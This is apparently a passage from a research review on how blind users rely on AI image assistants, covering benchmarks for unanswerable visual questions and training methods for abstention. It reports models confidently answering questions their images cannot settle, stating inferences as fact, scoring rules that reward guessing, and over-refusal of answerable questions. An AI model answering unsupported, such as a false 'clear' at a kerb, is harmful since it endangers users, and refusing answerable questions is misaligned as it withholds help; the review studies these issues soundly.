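Bad photos do cause errors, so a user who blames the photo may be right. But someone who can't see the photo can't tell whether it was bad or the model misread a good one. If the model misread a clearly photographed label, a second photo may not help. And if users blame their own camera work for every failure, their trust in the model won't fall when it should.

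Over-reliance also occurs in tasks that don't involve photos. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a blind computer user followed an AI's instructions for changing a screen-reader setting, and nothing happened. The user repeated the steps two or three times, "thinking maybe I missed something", before deciding that the instructions were wrong. Another participant in that study wanted AI to "just say so" when it doesn't know.

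An app could reduce self-blame by reporting what went wrong, such as that the photo was blurred, or that the text was sharp but the model had low confidence in a digit. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reports that most platforms give blind users little help of this kind, such as confidence ratings or alternative descriptions.

### Showing where models disagree

One way to help people catch errors is to show them several answers. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, collected nine descriptions of each of nine pictures, three from each of three models. They then gave each of 15 blind and low-vision people three pictures in each of three formats: one description, a list of all nine, and a combined version that noted where the descriptions agreed and differed. Participants had up to four minutes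 per picture to name any claims that seemed unreliable.

| Result | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People who saw the combined version flagged almost five times as many claims as those who heard one description, and they rated the descriptions as much less reliable. Their flags were also more often correct. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 88% of the flags on the combined version were correct, compared with 78% for a single description. This is better evidence than the lower ratings, which a warning that made people distrust everything would also produce.

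The fivefold increase still overstates how much better participants became at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. To calculate over-reliance, the researchers would have needed to count the wrong claims that participants heard but didn't flag.

The method also changed what people looked for. With one description, their most common reason for flagging was a lack of detail, which is a poor sign of error. One participant considered the description of a bar chart very reliable because it didn't use words such as "perhaps", although that chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. With several descriptions, people nearly always relied on disagreement between them, which is a better sign but can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. One person also doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of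 the models had mentioned it.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing the differences between the models' answers. One wanted to use the tool to follow the path of a tornado, and another tried it on a picture for navigation. For a medicine label, hearing that two models read 100 mg and one read 200 mg would be worth a minute's delay. A pedestrian can't wait that long, and if a car is outside the photo, all three models will miss it.

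### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measured how blind people respond to wrong answers while walking. There are no good figures for how often a false "clear" leads someone to step off a kerb or listen for less time, or for how many people would take silence to mean the path is clear. The studies also don't show how often people go ahead after being told "I cannot tell".

The figures may also not apply to current models, which make fewer mistakes. Rarer errors could lead people to check less. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, while over-reliance, the share of errors that users accept, rises from 60% to 90%. Users would then accept 18 errors in every 1,000 answers instead of 120. They would be safer overall but less likely to catch any particular mistake, which is dangerous if the mistake is about traffic.

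It is also unclear how reliance changes over months. Hong and Kacorri's participants used their app for a single session, and two weeks is a short time in which to encounter a serious error and learn from it.

### Testing reliance without putting people in danger

To measure over-reliance, researchers need an assistant to give wrong answers, and to measure it in walking, they also need people to move after hearing those answers. They can't wait for an assistant to direct someone into traffic, but they can plant errors where a mistake would do little or no harm.

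Some existing methods avoid danger by not requiring participants to walk. In *SceneScout*, Jain, Findlater and Gleason (2025) had ten blind and low-vision people explore streets on a computer, using AI descriptions of street-level photographs. The descriptions were accurate 72% of the time, and many of the errors were plausible and hard to detect without sight. A researcher could plant such errors in a description and ask people which route they would choose. Nobody would have to walk the route, but the test would measure people's plans rather than their actions.

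The next step is a staged route in a hall or a closed car park. Foam boxes can serve as obstacles, a strip of rubber as a kerb and loudspeakers as traffic. The researchers script the assistant so that it sometimes says "clear" when a box is ahead, sometimes says "I cannot tell" and sometimes stays silent. Participants also walk the route without the assistant to provide the comparison for the third column of the table.

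The number of planted errors in a test affects how much participants rely on the AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram-making tool that went wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Participants in a walking test would likewise learn to be suspicious if the assistant often told them the way was clear when it wasn't. At a more realistic error rate of 3%, though, one person would need more than 1,300 trials to hear 40 wrong answers. It is more practical to give 40 people one planted error each, after a run of right answers.

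Researchers should measure how a person approaches a hazard and end each trial before they reach it. They can record how soon the person sets off, how fast they walk, whether they search more widely with the cane and whether they ask the assistant again. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 2.4 metres if a companion takes one second to call "stop" and the person takes another second to obey. Each trial should therefore end at least three metres before anything that could trip them, even a foam obstacle.

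An orientation and mobility specialist should walk within arm's reach of the participant and be free to intervene at any time. The specialist has to know where the obstacles are but shouldn't hear the assistant's replies, because a change in the specialist's breathing or pace could reveal an error. The participant can hear the replies through open-ear headphones.

Having a companion present may lead some people to take more risks, because someone will catch them, and others to take fewer, because someone is watching. Comparing the same person's behaviour after right answers, wrong answers and abstentions removes part of this effect, since the companion is there each time, but it doesn't show what the person would do alone.

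Nobody should step off the kerb at a real road because of a planted answer. Participants can stand well back and say when they would go, as learners do in Troisi and Sauerburger's lessons. The Twitter study showed that saying "I would go now" is weaker evidence than going. On the staged route, the researchers could have the same people both say when they would go and actually go, then check how well the first predicts the second.

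Researchers should tell participants in advance that some answers will be wrong, but not which ones. The warning will probably make participants more careful than usual, so the test may underestimate over-reliance. It may still detect some, because participants in MacLeod and colleagues' study believed wrong captions after a similar warning. For tests involving medicine, researchers can use empty bottles with labels for invented drugs.

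The researchers should reveal every planted error before participants leave. Otherwise, someone who heard a long run of correct answers might end up trusting a real assistant too much.

A staged test can also be followed by everyday use. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 11 blind people try Be My AI on set tasks in a laboratory, use it in their daily lives for ten days and then discuss what had happened. The study produced 418 interactions. A study of reliance could use the same design to test whether people who accept planted errors in the laboratory also check the assistant's answers less at home. Researchers should not plant errors during the home period, because nobody would be there to step in.

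## Can models tell when an image does not answer the question?

A blind user often can't check whether a photo shows what they are asking about, so the assistant has to notice when it doesn't. Researchers have tested whether models notice, using blind people's own photos and questions designed to be unanswerable. In a September 2026 test, models usually answered unanswerable questions, although they recognised most of them as unanswerable when asked.

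### What blind people's photos leave out

VizWiz was a phone app, released in 2011, that let blind people take a photo and record a spoken question about it. Gurari, Li and colleagues turned 31,173 of these questions into a dataset in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018). They collected ten answers to each question from crowd workers, who could also reply "unsuitable image" if the photo was too blurred, dark or bright, or "unanswerable" if the photo didn't contain the answer.

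For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the answers were one of those two replies. One person asked what type of pills they had, and the workers called the image unsuitable. Other photos didn't show an expiry date or an oven's temperature setting.

On VizWiz, a model given only the photo was fairly good at predicting which questions were unanswerable, with an average precision of 64 out of 100. Adding the question raised this to 72. VizWiz therefore largely tests whether a model can recognise a bad photo. A model could do well on it and still accept a sharp photo of the wrong stretch of road.

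### Making questions unanswerable

Writing unanswerable questions by hand takes a lot of work, so Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) altered existing questions or their images for *UNK-VQA*. They replaced a noun in the question, negated the question, swapped the photo for a similar one, masked the relevant object or pasted another part of the photo over it. More than 4,000 crowd workers helped check which questions had become unanswerable.

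Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, altered multiple-choice questions to make a test called MM-UPD. They removed the right option, replaced the options with those from another question, or paired the question with the wrong image. A model earned credit only if it answered the original question correctly and declined the altered one. GPT-4V answered up to 80% of the originals correctly, but when the altered version lacked the right option, it got both right in only 49% of pairs.

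*TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes computer code, geometry diagrams and tables with blanked-out cells, as well as everyday photos. For the photos, people wrote questions about things that were hidden, indistinct or outside the frame. One question was whether everyone at a ribbon-cutting wore black shoes, but the shoes of three of the five people were out of sight.

In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) asked models about things that don't exist, such as what a mechanical horse consumes. GPT-4.1 abstained on 14% of questions about fictional and mythological figures when it had four wrong answers to choose from, and on 79% when it had no options. LLaVA, a small open model, had the highest abstention rate on questions without options, at more than 95%. But it also abstained on 97% of ordinary questions that had answers, so its high rate didn't show that it could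 tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

### Passing without comparing the question and the picture

Altering a question can leave a clue. For example, if every table with a blank cell is labeled "unanswerable", a model can learn to look for blanks and ignore the question.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured how much such clues reveal. They gave the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the text or only the image from each item and recorded the numbers inside the model just before it would start to answer. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the question was answerable. If a test has no shortcuts, the probe should do no better than guessing, because the numbers come from only half of each item.

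| Test | Accuracy from text only | Accuracy from image only | Highest accuracy on any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| MM-UPD | 90% | 54% | 99.8%, from text, when the right option was missing |
| TUBench | 69% | 61% | 99.7%, from images of tables with blanked cells |
| VAD-R | 48% | 48% | 50% |

The probe's UNK-VQA scores are about what it would get by always choosing the more common label. But on TUBench's everyday photos, it was right 78% of the time using only the question's wording, even though people wrote those questions by hand.

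The probe shows that shortcuts exist but doesn't prove that any particular model used them. Even so, a high score on MM-UPD or TUBench is only weak evidence that a model checked whether the picture contained the answer.

### Gaps in ordinary photographs

VAD-R, the last test in the table, is He and Chen's own. It uses unedited photographs in which the evidence really is missing. They built it in three stages:

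1. An AI model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote questions about the photos and explained why each was answerable or unanswerable. After a first quality check, 30,386 questions remained.
2. A probe tried to predict each label from the question's text. The researchers kept roughly the third of the questions on which it did worst, which left 8,357, of which 4,066 were supposedly unanswerable.
3. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the unanswerable questions against the photos and approved 926. The researchers added 926 answerable questions, making 1,852 in all.

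The probe that filtered the questions and the one that later tested them for shortcuts both used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The later probe's 48% accuracy therefore partly reflects that filtering, and a probe built on another model might still find shortcuts. A human expert checked 100 of the 300 questions reserved for testing models and confirmed 93.

He and Chen sorted the unanswerable questions by what was missing. The table pairs each kind of gap with an invented safety example. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have more than one gap.

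| What is wrong | Share | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Too small or low in resolution | 52.4% | "What dose is on that box?" with the box across the room |
| Blocked or not visible | 44.3% | "Is a car coming?" with a parked van hiding the road |
| Outside the frame | 11.4% | "Is there a handrail?" with the sides of the stairs cut off |
| Unreadable text | 11.1% | "When do these tablets expire?" with glare over the date |
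| Not present | 9.5% | "How many seconds are left to cross?" at a signal with no countdown |
| Needs outside information | 1.7% | "Can I take this with my other tablets?" with a perfectly clear label |

Only 16 questions are of the last kind, although many questions about medicines would be.

### Answering the question or judging it

He and Chen tested 11 models on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. In one version, a model received only the photo and the question. In the other, it had to say whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

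The eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when asked them directly, and the three closed models on 16.3%. When asked instead whether the questions were answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%.

| Model | Abstained when asked directly | Recognised as unanswerable when asked | Answerable questions wrongly rejected when asked |
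|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.7% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 81.5% | 25.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 4.6% | 91.4% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
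| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

Qwen3.6-27B had an advantage because the researchers had used it to approve the unanswerable questions when they built the test. They also used it to judge whether each model's direct reply was an abstention. Neither fact explains why the other ten models showed the same gap.

The gap also appeared when models had to read text, as they would on a medicine label. The closed models abstained on 29% to 48% of the unanswerable text questions when asked directly, but recognised 95% to 100% of them as unanswerable when asked to judge. These percentages are rough because there were only 21 such questions. Models did worse on counting, where none abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable questions when asked directly.

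### Have newer models improved?

The closed models in He and Chen's test are small, cheap versions. Larger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon appear to have no VAD-R results.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on its ClueProbe benchmark, which has 1,721 questions about 598 natural videos. When asked directly, GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on 47.9% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 39.4%. When the instructions explicitly allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal, the rates rose to 78.0% and 86.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had abstained on only 22.5% of VAD-R's questions when asked directly, so part of the apparent improvement may come from ClueProbe being easier.

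ClueProbe also includes questions that the video gives a clue about but doesn't settle. On 82% of these, GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer the clue supported but stated it as fact. For example, if a pedestrian signal is out of view but other people have started to cross, an assistant could reasonably say "The walk sign is probably on." If it said "The walk sign is on," the user wouldn't know that it had never seen the sign.

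Newer models still miss the simplest case, when there is no image at all. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 science questions. The 28 models tested, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5, noted the missing images in only 9.2% of their replies. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), when given no images, Gemma 4, an open Google model, declined 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A model that declines one type of question when the image is missing may therefore not decline another.

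### Information that doesn't reach the answer

He and Chen then looked inside two of the open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, to find out whether they had registered the missing evidence. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states for answerable questions and those for unanswerable ones. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, d, along which they could score any new question:

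z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is the hidden state just before the model starts its reply, c is a central point and σ sets the scale. A high score marks the question as answerable and a low score as unanswerable.

The researchers found the direction using prompts that asked the 3B model to judge whether questions were answerable. They then used it to score the model's hidden states when it was simply asked the question. A randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 90% of the time for the 3B model and 94% for the 7B model. Yet when asked the questions directly, the 3B model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable ones and the 7B model on 18.5%.

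He and Chen hypothesize that training rewards models for producing helpful content, which biases them towards answering even when their hidden states encode that the evidence is insufficient. This fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by changing how a model was first trained.

A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, and this one might be detecting, for example, how small an object is in the photo. The models succeeded when asked to judge whether an image answers a question, which is better evidence that they can use something like this signal. According to Zhang and colleagues, models in an earlier test with synthetic physics videos also registered the need to abstain but didn't express it.

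The signal is also imperfect. If the 3B model's scores follow bell curves like those in the robot-monitor example, an assistant that relied on those scores and limited over-refusals to 5% would catch only about 57% of the unanswerable questions. He and Chen's Rep2Act training method and the steering method in *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) both use internal signals to change whether a model answers.

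### The cost of asking first

A developer could have the model judge whether each question is answerable before answering it. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught nearly all the unanswerable questions this way, but it also rejected 61.6% of the answerable ones, as the last column of the results table shows.

Suppose a user asks 100 questions and about 29 are unanswerable, as in VizWiz. At the rates in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 would identify all 29 but also reject 44 of the 71 answerable questions. GPT-5.4 mini would identify 26 and wrongly reject seven. Blind people's photos are often worse than those in VAD-R, so the real numbers could differ.

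Other attempts to make models more cautious had similar drawbacks. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of exam questions that the researchers had made unanswerable. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first one's answers raised the abstention rate to 82.9%, but lowered the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 60.7% to 38.2%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested models on computer-generated rooms where furniture hid the object in question. "Cannot determine" was always among the options, but GPT-5-mini chose it for only 8.4% of the unanswerable questions. Telling the model to check what was visible raised this to 30.4% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%.

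ClueProbe suggests that models can refuse far fewer answerable questions. With the instructions that allowed a guess, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused no more than 0.5% of them. The option to guess may have helped, since a slightly uncertain model doesn't have to refuse. VAD-R's answerable questions were probably also harder, because its filter kept the ones whose labels were difficult to predict.

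Recognising a bad view is also different from knowing which view would be better, and an assistant that tells its user to turn the phone to the left has to do both. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, GPT-5.4 picked the most informative of five views 70.9% of the time when asked to choose. When it first had to decide whether it needed another view, it succeeded only 28.5% of the time, even counting the cases where it answered correctly from the original view.

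### What these tests leave out

VAD-R uses still photographs, so it can't test whether a model recognises that it needs to see how something is moving. ClueProbe includes questions about what happens before or after a video, but its videos show household and other daily activities. A model that admits it can't predict what someone will do next with a dog might still predict that no car will come.

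The tests also contain few questions about whether to act. VAD-R's questions are about counting, reading text, visual details and position. Guo and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions, which would exclude "Can I go?" and "Is it safe?" When Gurari and colleagues prepared VizWiz for publication, they removed photos of prescriptions to protect people's privacy, along with some of the questions where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

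Like *EgoBlind*'s accuracy scores, VAD-R's main scores count every error equally, so inventing the number on a distant billboard counts as much as inventing a dose would.

### What a safety test would need

A safety test should ask questions as users do, without offering "I cannot tell" as an option. Otherwise, the test could show the 94.9% recognition rate for an assistant that abstains only 16.3% of the time in use.

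The test should also prevent a model from passing by looking at only the question or only the picture. One way is to use two photos from the same kerb, one showing only the pedestrian signal and the other only the road to the left, and ask the same two questions about each.

| Photo | "Is the walk sign on?" | "Is there a car on the road to the left?" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | Answer | Abstain |
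| Road to the left only | Abstain | Answer |

Each question and each photo appears twice, once where the model should answer and once where it should abstain, so neither the question nor the photo alone is enough to determine the correct response. A model that always abstained would be right only half the time.

The same photos can then test "Can I go?", which neither of them can settle. Testers need a wider recording of the road to know whether each moment was dangerous. They can then calculate two rates:

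false-clear rate = dangerous moments when the model says or implies "safe" / all dangerous moments

over-refusal rate = answerable questions on which the model abstains / all answerable questions

Testers should separately count every "safe" answer that the photo couldn't support, including those where no car happened to come. Otherwise, a model could get credit for luck. The test also needs far more questions than VAD-R, because a model that never answers "safe" at 150 dangerous moments could still do so at 2% of all such moments.

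Asking each question several times would show whether a correct reply was luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and videos from 522 tasks and gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts.

One false clear is enough to put someone in danger. Suppose a model returns "clear" on 10% of independent attempts at a scene it can't judge, and abstains on the rest. Someone who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting "clear" at least once. Testers should therefore report how many scenes produce at least one false clear, as well as the average rate.

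They should also move the camera slightly between attempts. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, GPT-5-mini compared the sizes of two objects in real photos taken from different viewpoints. It contradicted itself on 30 of 35 pairs, each time favouring the object that looked larger in the photo.

Testers should similarly check whether leading questions change a model's reply. They could ask "Is it clear?", "It's clear now, isn't it?" and "There's a car coming, isn't there?" about the same scene, and count how often the reply changes with the wording. ClueProbe includes questions that suggest a right or wrong answer, and others that state that the video clearly shows the answer. The models it tested this way generally rejected wrong suggestions when they had the video. A safety test should also use leading questions when the picture can't show that the suggestion is wrong, such as when a van hides the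 road.

Finally, testers should follow each "I cannot tell" with "Are you sure?" If the model then says "clear", it has given a careful user a false or unsupported clear.

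## How can a model be trained to say "I cannot tell"?

A model that recognises a question as unanswerable may still answer it, partly because of how developers score answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A guess with a probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues, which showed that confident guesses usually outscore admissions of uncertainty under such scoring.

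Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, can make this habitual. In a common version, the model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes eight replies about a dose hidden by glare. One is right by luck, five are wrong and two are "I cannot tell". The table shows how far each reply scores above or below the average, with and without a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer.

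| Reply | No penalty | Nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right, by luck | +0.875 | +6.5 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −3.5 |
| "I cannot tell" | −0.125 | +5.5 |

With the penalty, training encourages abstentions instead of discouraging each one as much as a wrong answer. The lucky guess still scores best in this group, but most guesses are wrong, so guessing scores worse than abstaining on average.

### How large the penalty should be

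Let a right answer score +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A model that answers with a probability p of being right scores, on average,

p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only when

p > k/(1 + k)

This is Chow's rule written as a reward.

| Penalty k | Answering pays only above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 9,999 | 99.99% |

*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) reports that the contest gave one point for a right answer and took one away for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raised the expected score whenever the guess was more likely to be right than wrong, which would be a terrible rule for judging whether it is safe to step off a kerb.

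The last row matches the earlier threshold for saying "safe", which allowed a one in 10,000 chance of danger. False alarms did far less harm in that example, so the large penalty should apply only to false clears. If every error carried a 9,999-point penalty, the model would learn not to report a car it had detected with 99% confidence.

Developers can also reward abstaining directly. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses k and an abstention scores a, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being correct exceeds (k + a)/(1 + k). With k = 1, raising a from 0 to 0.5 raises this threshold from 50% to 75%. If a reaches 1, answering can never score higher than abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward in text-only models and found that moderate values could greatly reduce wrong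 answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

### Why calibration becomes the limit

A threshold of 99.99% is useful only if the model can tell 99.99% from 99.9%. Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time when it says "safe", and the penalty k for a wrong "safe" is 9,999 points. Each "safe" answer loses about nine points on average. But 1,000 such answers have a 37% chance of containing no errors, in which case training would reward every one.

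The penalty can also teach the model never to answer. A model that is right 75% of the time would lose an average of 2,499 points per answer. The easiest way to improve its score is to abstain on every question, and it might then never learn which ones it can answer.

Much looser targets already leave most questions unanswered. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested a filter on 1,440 claims about whether objects were present in pictures. The filter could assert only 18% of the claims when false claims were limited to 5%, and 40% when the limit was 20%. Ortiz adds that a confidence threshold gives a false sense of security if confidence doesn't fall when the evidence gets worse, for example when a video has fewer frames. A model that is 99% confident whether its view is clear or blocked will pass the threshold in both cases.

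### A second network that decides whether to answer

An early approach left the answering model unchanged and added a selector, a second network that decides whether to release each answer. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, trained a selector for each of four models that answered questions about everyday photos. Each selector received the model's answer and its internal representations of the image, the question and the two combined. It learned from about 86,000 questions with known answers to predict how accurate each new answer would be.

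The most accurate of the four models was right about 70% of the time. When it used its own probabilities to decide what to answer, it could answer only 6.8% of questions while keeping errors to 1%. With the selector, it could answer 15.7%. A perfect selector, which withheld every wrong answer and no right ones, would have let it answer about 66%.

The table shows what happened to that model as the penalty rose.

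| Penalty k | Questions answered | Error rate | Average score with selector | Average score if it always answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 40% | 5.4% | 0.26 | −1.53 |
| 100 | 11% | 0.6% | 0.08 | −21.6 |

The models are now obsolete, but the pattern still matters. With a penalty of 100, the system answered one question in nine, and its error rate was still 60 times the rate of one in 10,000 used in the crossing example.

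Whitehead and colleagues also tested which inputs the selector needed. When the selector received only the image or only the question, the model could answer almost no questions at 1% risk.

### Fine-tuning and the answers it loses

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers collect questions, label some with "I don't know" and train the model to reproduce the labels. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* describes how the team then trained the model on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The right answer was marked as better than "I don't know" when the system could answer the question, and "I don't know" was marked as better than an invented answer when it couldn't.

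The team counted a question as unanswerable if its current system had difficulty answering it correctly. That definition covers a clearly photographed label that the model misreads, as well as a dose printed on the back of the bottle, where the camera can't see it. It suits a contest, but the annotations go out of date. If a better model can read the label, the old data will train it to refuse questions it could answer.

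Fine-tuning can also make a model lose correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that had already learned a multiple-choice task. Zhang fine-tuned one copy on 1,354 examples, half of them answerable. Zhang left another copy unchanged but added a veto, which replaced an answer with "none of the above" when a simple probe classified the question as unanswerable. The probe used the model's scores for every possible first token of the reply.

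The table compares them on 5,052 unanswerable questions and 5,626 answerable ones.

| Method | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Veto, strictest limit on lost answers | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, limit of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| Veto, probe's default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

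Total accuracy understates this loss because the 33 corrected answers partly offset the 140 lost ones. Earlier training had also taught the model to answer 57 of these questions correctly for the first time, but after fine-tuning it still answered only 23 of them correctly. A user could find that an app no longer reads a label it read last week.

Fine-tuning did better on a new set of diagram questions. It lost four right answers, corrected five wrong ones, and declined more of the unanswerable questions than the veto with the 0.5% limit did. How much it over-refuses therefore depends heavily on the questions.

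Zhang chose the veto's threshold to limit lost answers, which makes sense for a product whose users mostly want labels read. But this choice sets no limit on wrong answers, and with the 0.5% limit on lost answers, the system still answered 26% of the unanswerable questions. To prevent false clears, a developer would instead limit the unsupported answers that get through and accept the resulting over-refusals.

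Every question also had a "none of the above" option, and the questions resembled those in MM-UPD, where the wording alone often reveals which ones are unanswerable. The probe may therefore do worse on a blind user's own questions and photos.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state how confident it is and then to abstain when that number is low. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, gave two open vision-language models about 50,000 examples of answers with confidence scores, followed by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts. The reward included a penalty of

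(c − a)²

where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is smallest when c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time, for example, has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

After training, a model that stated less than 50% confidence zoomed in on the part of the picture it had relied on most and tried again. If its confidence was still below 50%, it abstained.

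On a hard set of questions about whether objects were present, ordinary reinforcement learning left an average gap of 27.2 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, which SAVOR reduced to 8.5 points. That improvement would help an app decide when to ask for another photo of a label, but the remaining gap is far too large for a threshold of 99.99%.

SAVOR also rewards abstentions, but only on questions that the model gets wrong in most of its own attempts. This means people don't have to label unanswerable questions, but it could backfire at a kerb. Suppose a parked van hides the road and the model answers "clear" in all eight attempts. If no car happens to be behind the van, all eight answers count as right, so training would treat the question as answerable, penalise abstaining and teach the model to certify a road it can't see.

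A single confidence score can't show whether a model is unsure of what it sees or of its reasoning about it. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan therefore trained models to give separate scores for vision and reasoning. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that these scores often didn't depend on what the model had written. When the researchers varied parts of the written reasoning, the vision score barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training and 70% to 79% afterwards. A score could still be accurate if it came straight from the image, but a user couldn't rely on the model's description to explain it.

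### Scoring each step

Reddy and colleagues address lucky guesses by scoring how the model reached its answer. Their model first describes the picture, then judges whether the description supports a conclusion, and then replies. In one example, the model correctly notes that some capsules have no label, then treats them as vitamins and offers advice. Scoring only the final reply can't show whether the model misread the picture or read it correctly and then drew an unjustified conclusion.

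They built the method in three stages:

1. AI models wrote 3,000 examples of this reasoning. Half were sound, a quarter described the picture wrongly, and a quarter described it correctly but drew a conclusion with the wrong level of confidence.
2. The researchers trained a small model, HumblePRM, to mark each step as right or wrong.
3. HumblePRM's marks served as the reward while another model practised on 2,500 pictures and questions.

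For comparison, they trained a second marker on the same examples but labelled only the outcome.

| Model and reward | Abstained on ambiguous pictures | Abstained on clear, safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, before | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, outcome only | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, each step | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, before | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, outcome only | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma, each step | 38.8% | 1.8% |

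Scoring each step made Qwen abstain more often when abstention was warranted and less often when it wasn't. Gemma improved much less and still answered most of the ambiguous questions.

The size of the gain also depends on how the replies are marked. Under a scheme that also counted confident refusals as wrong, Qwen's rate rose only from 48.7% to 61.6%. AI models decided which pictures were ambiguous and marked the replies, with no human check. The researchers also did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

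HumblePRM's training pictures also mix abstaining with refusing. Many could show either something innocent or something illicit, such as supplements or illegal drugs. A model trained on them may learn to be wary of suspicious objects, which would not help it notice that a van is hiding the road.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) went further by rewarding a text-only model for correctly naming the missing information after it abstained. A vision assistant trained that way could ask for a view of the road to the left instead of only declining to answer.

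### Rep2Act chooses before it replies

He and Chen found that models' internal numbers separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than their replies did. Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model first choose a token, A for "answer" or U for "unanswerable", then write its reasoning and finally its reply.

Rep2Act makes that choice by averaging two estimates of the probability that the question is answerable. One comes from a routing head, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states at the layers where the two kinds of question differ most. The other comes from the model's ordinary scores for the tokens A and U. Rep2Act chooses A if the average is at least 50%. For example, if the routing head gives A a 30% chance and the token scores give it 60%, the average is 45%, so the model abstains.

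Training combines four losses, which are penalties that the training process tries to reduce:

L = L_LM + λ_r L_route + λ_m L_margin + λ_c L_RC

The λ values set the weight of each loss.

- L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the correct reasoning and reply.
- L_route penalises the routing head for giving the correct choice a low probability.
- L_margin penalises the model unless the correct token beats the other by a set margin. If the margin is 2 and U correctly leads by only 0.5, the loss is 1.5.
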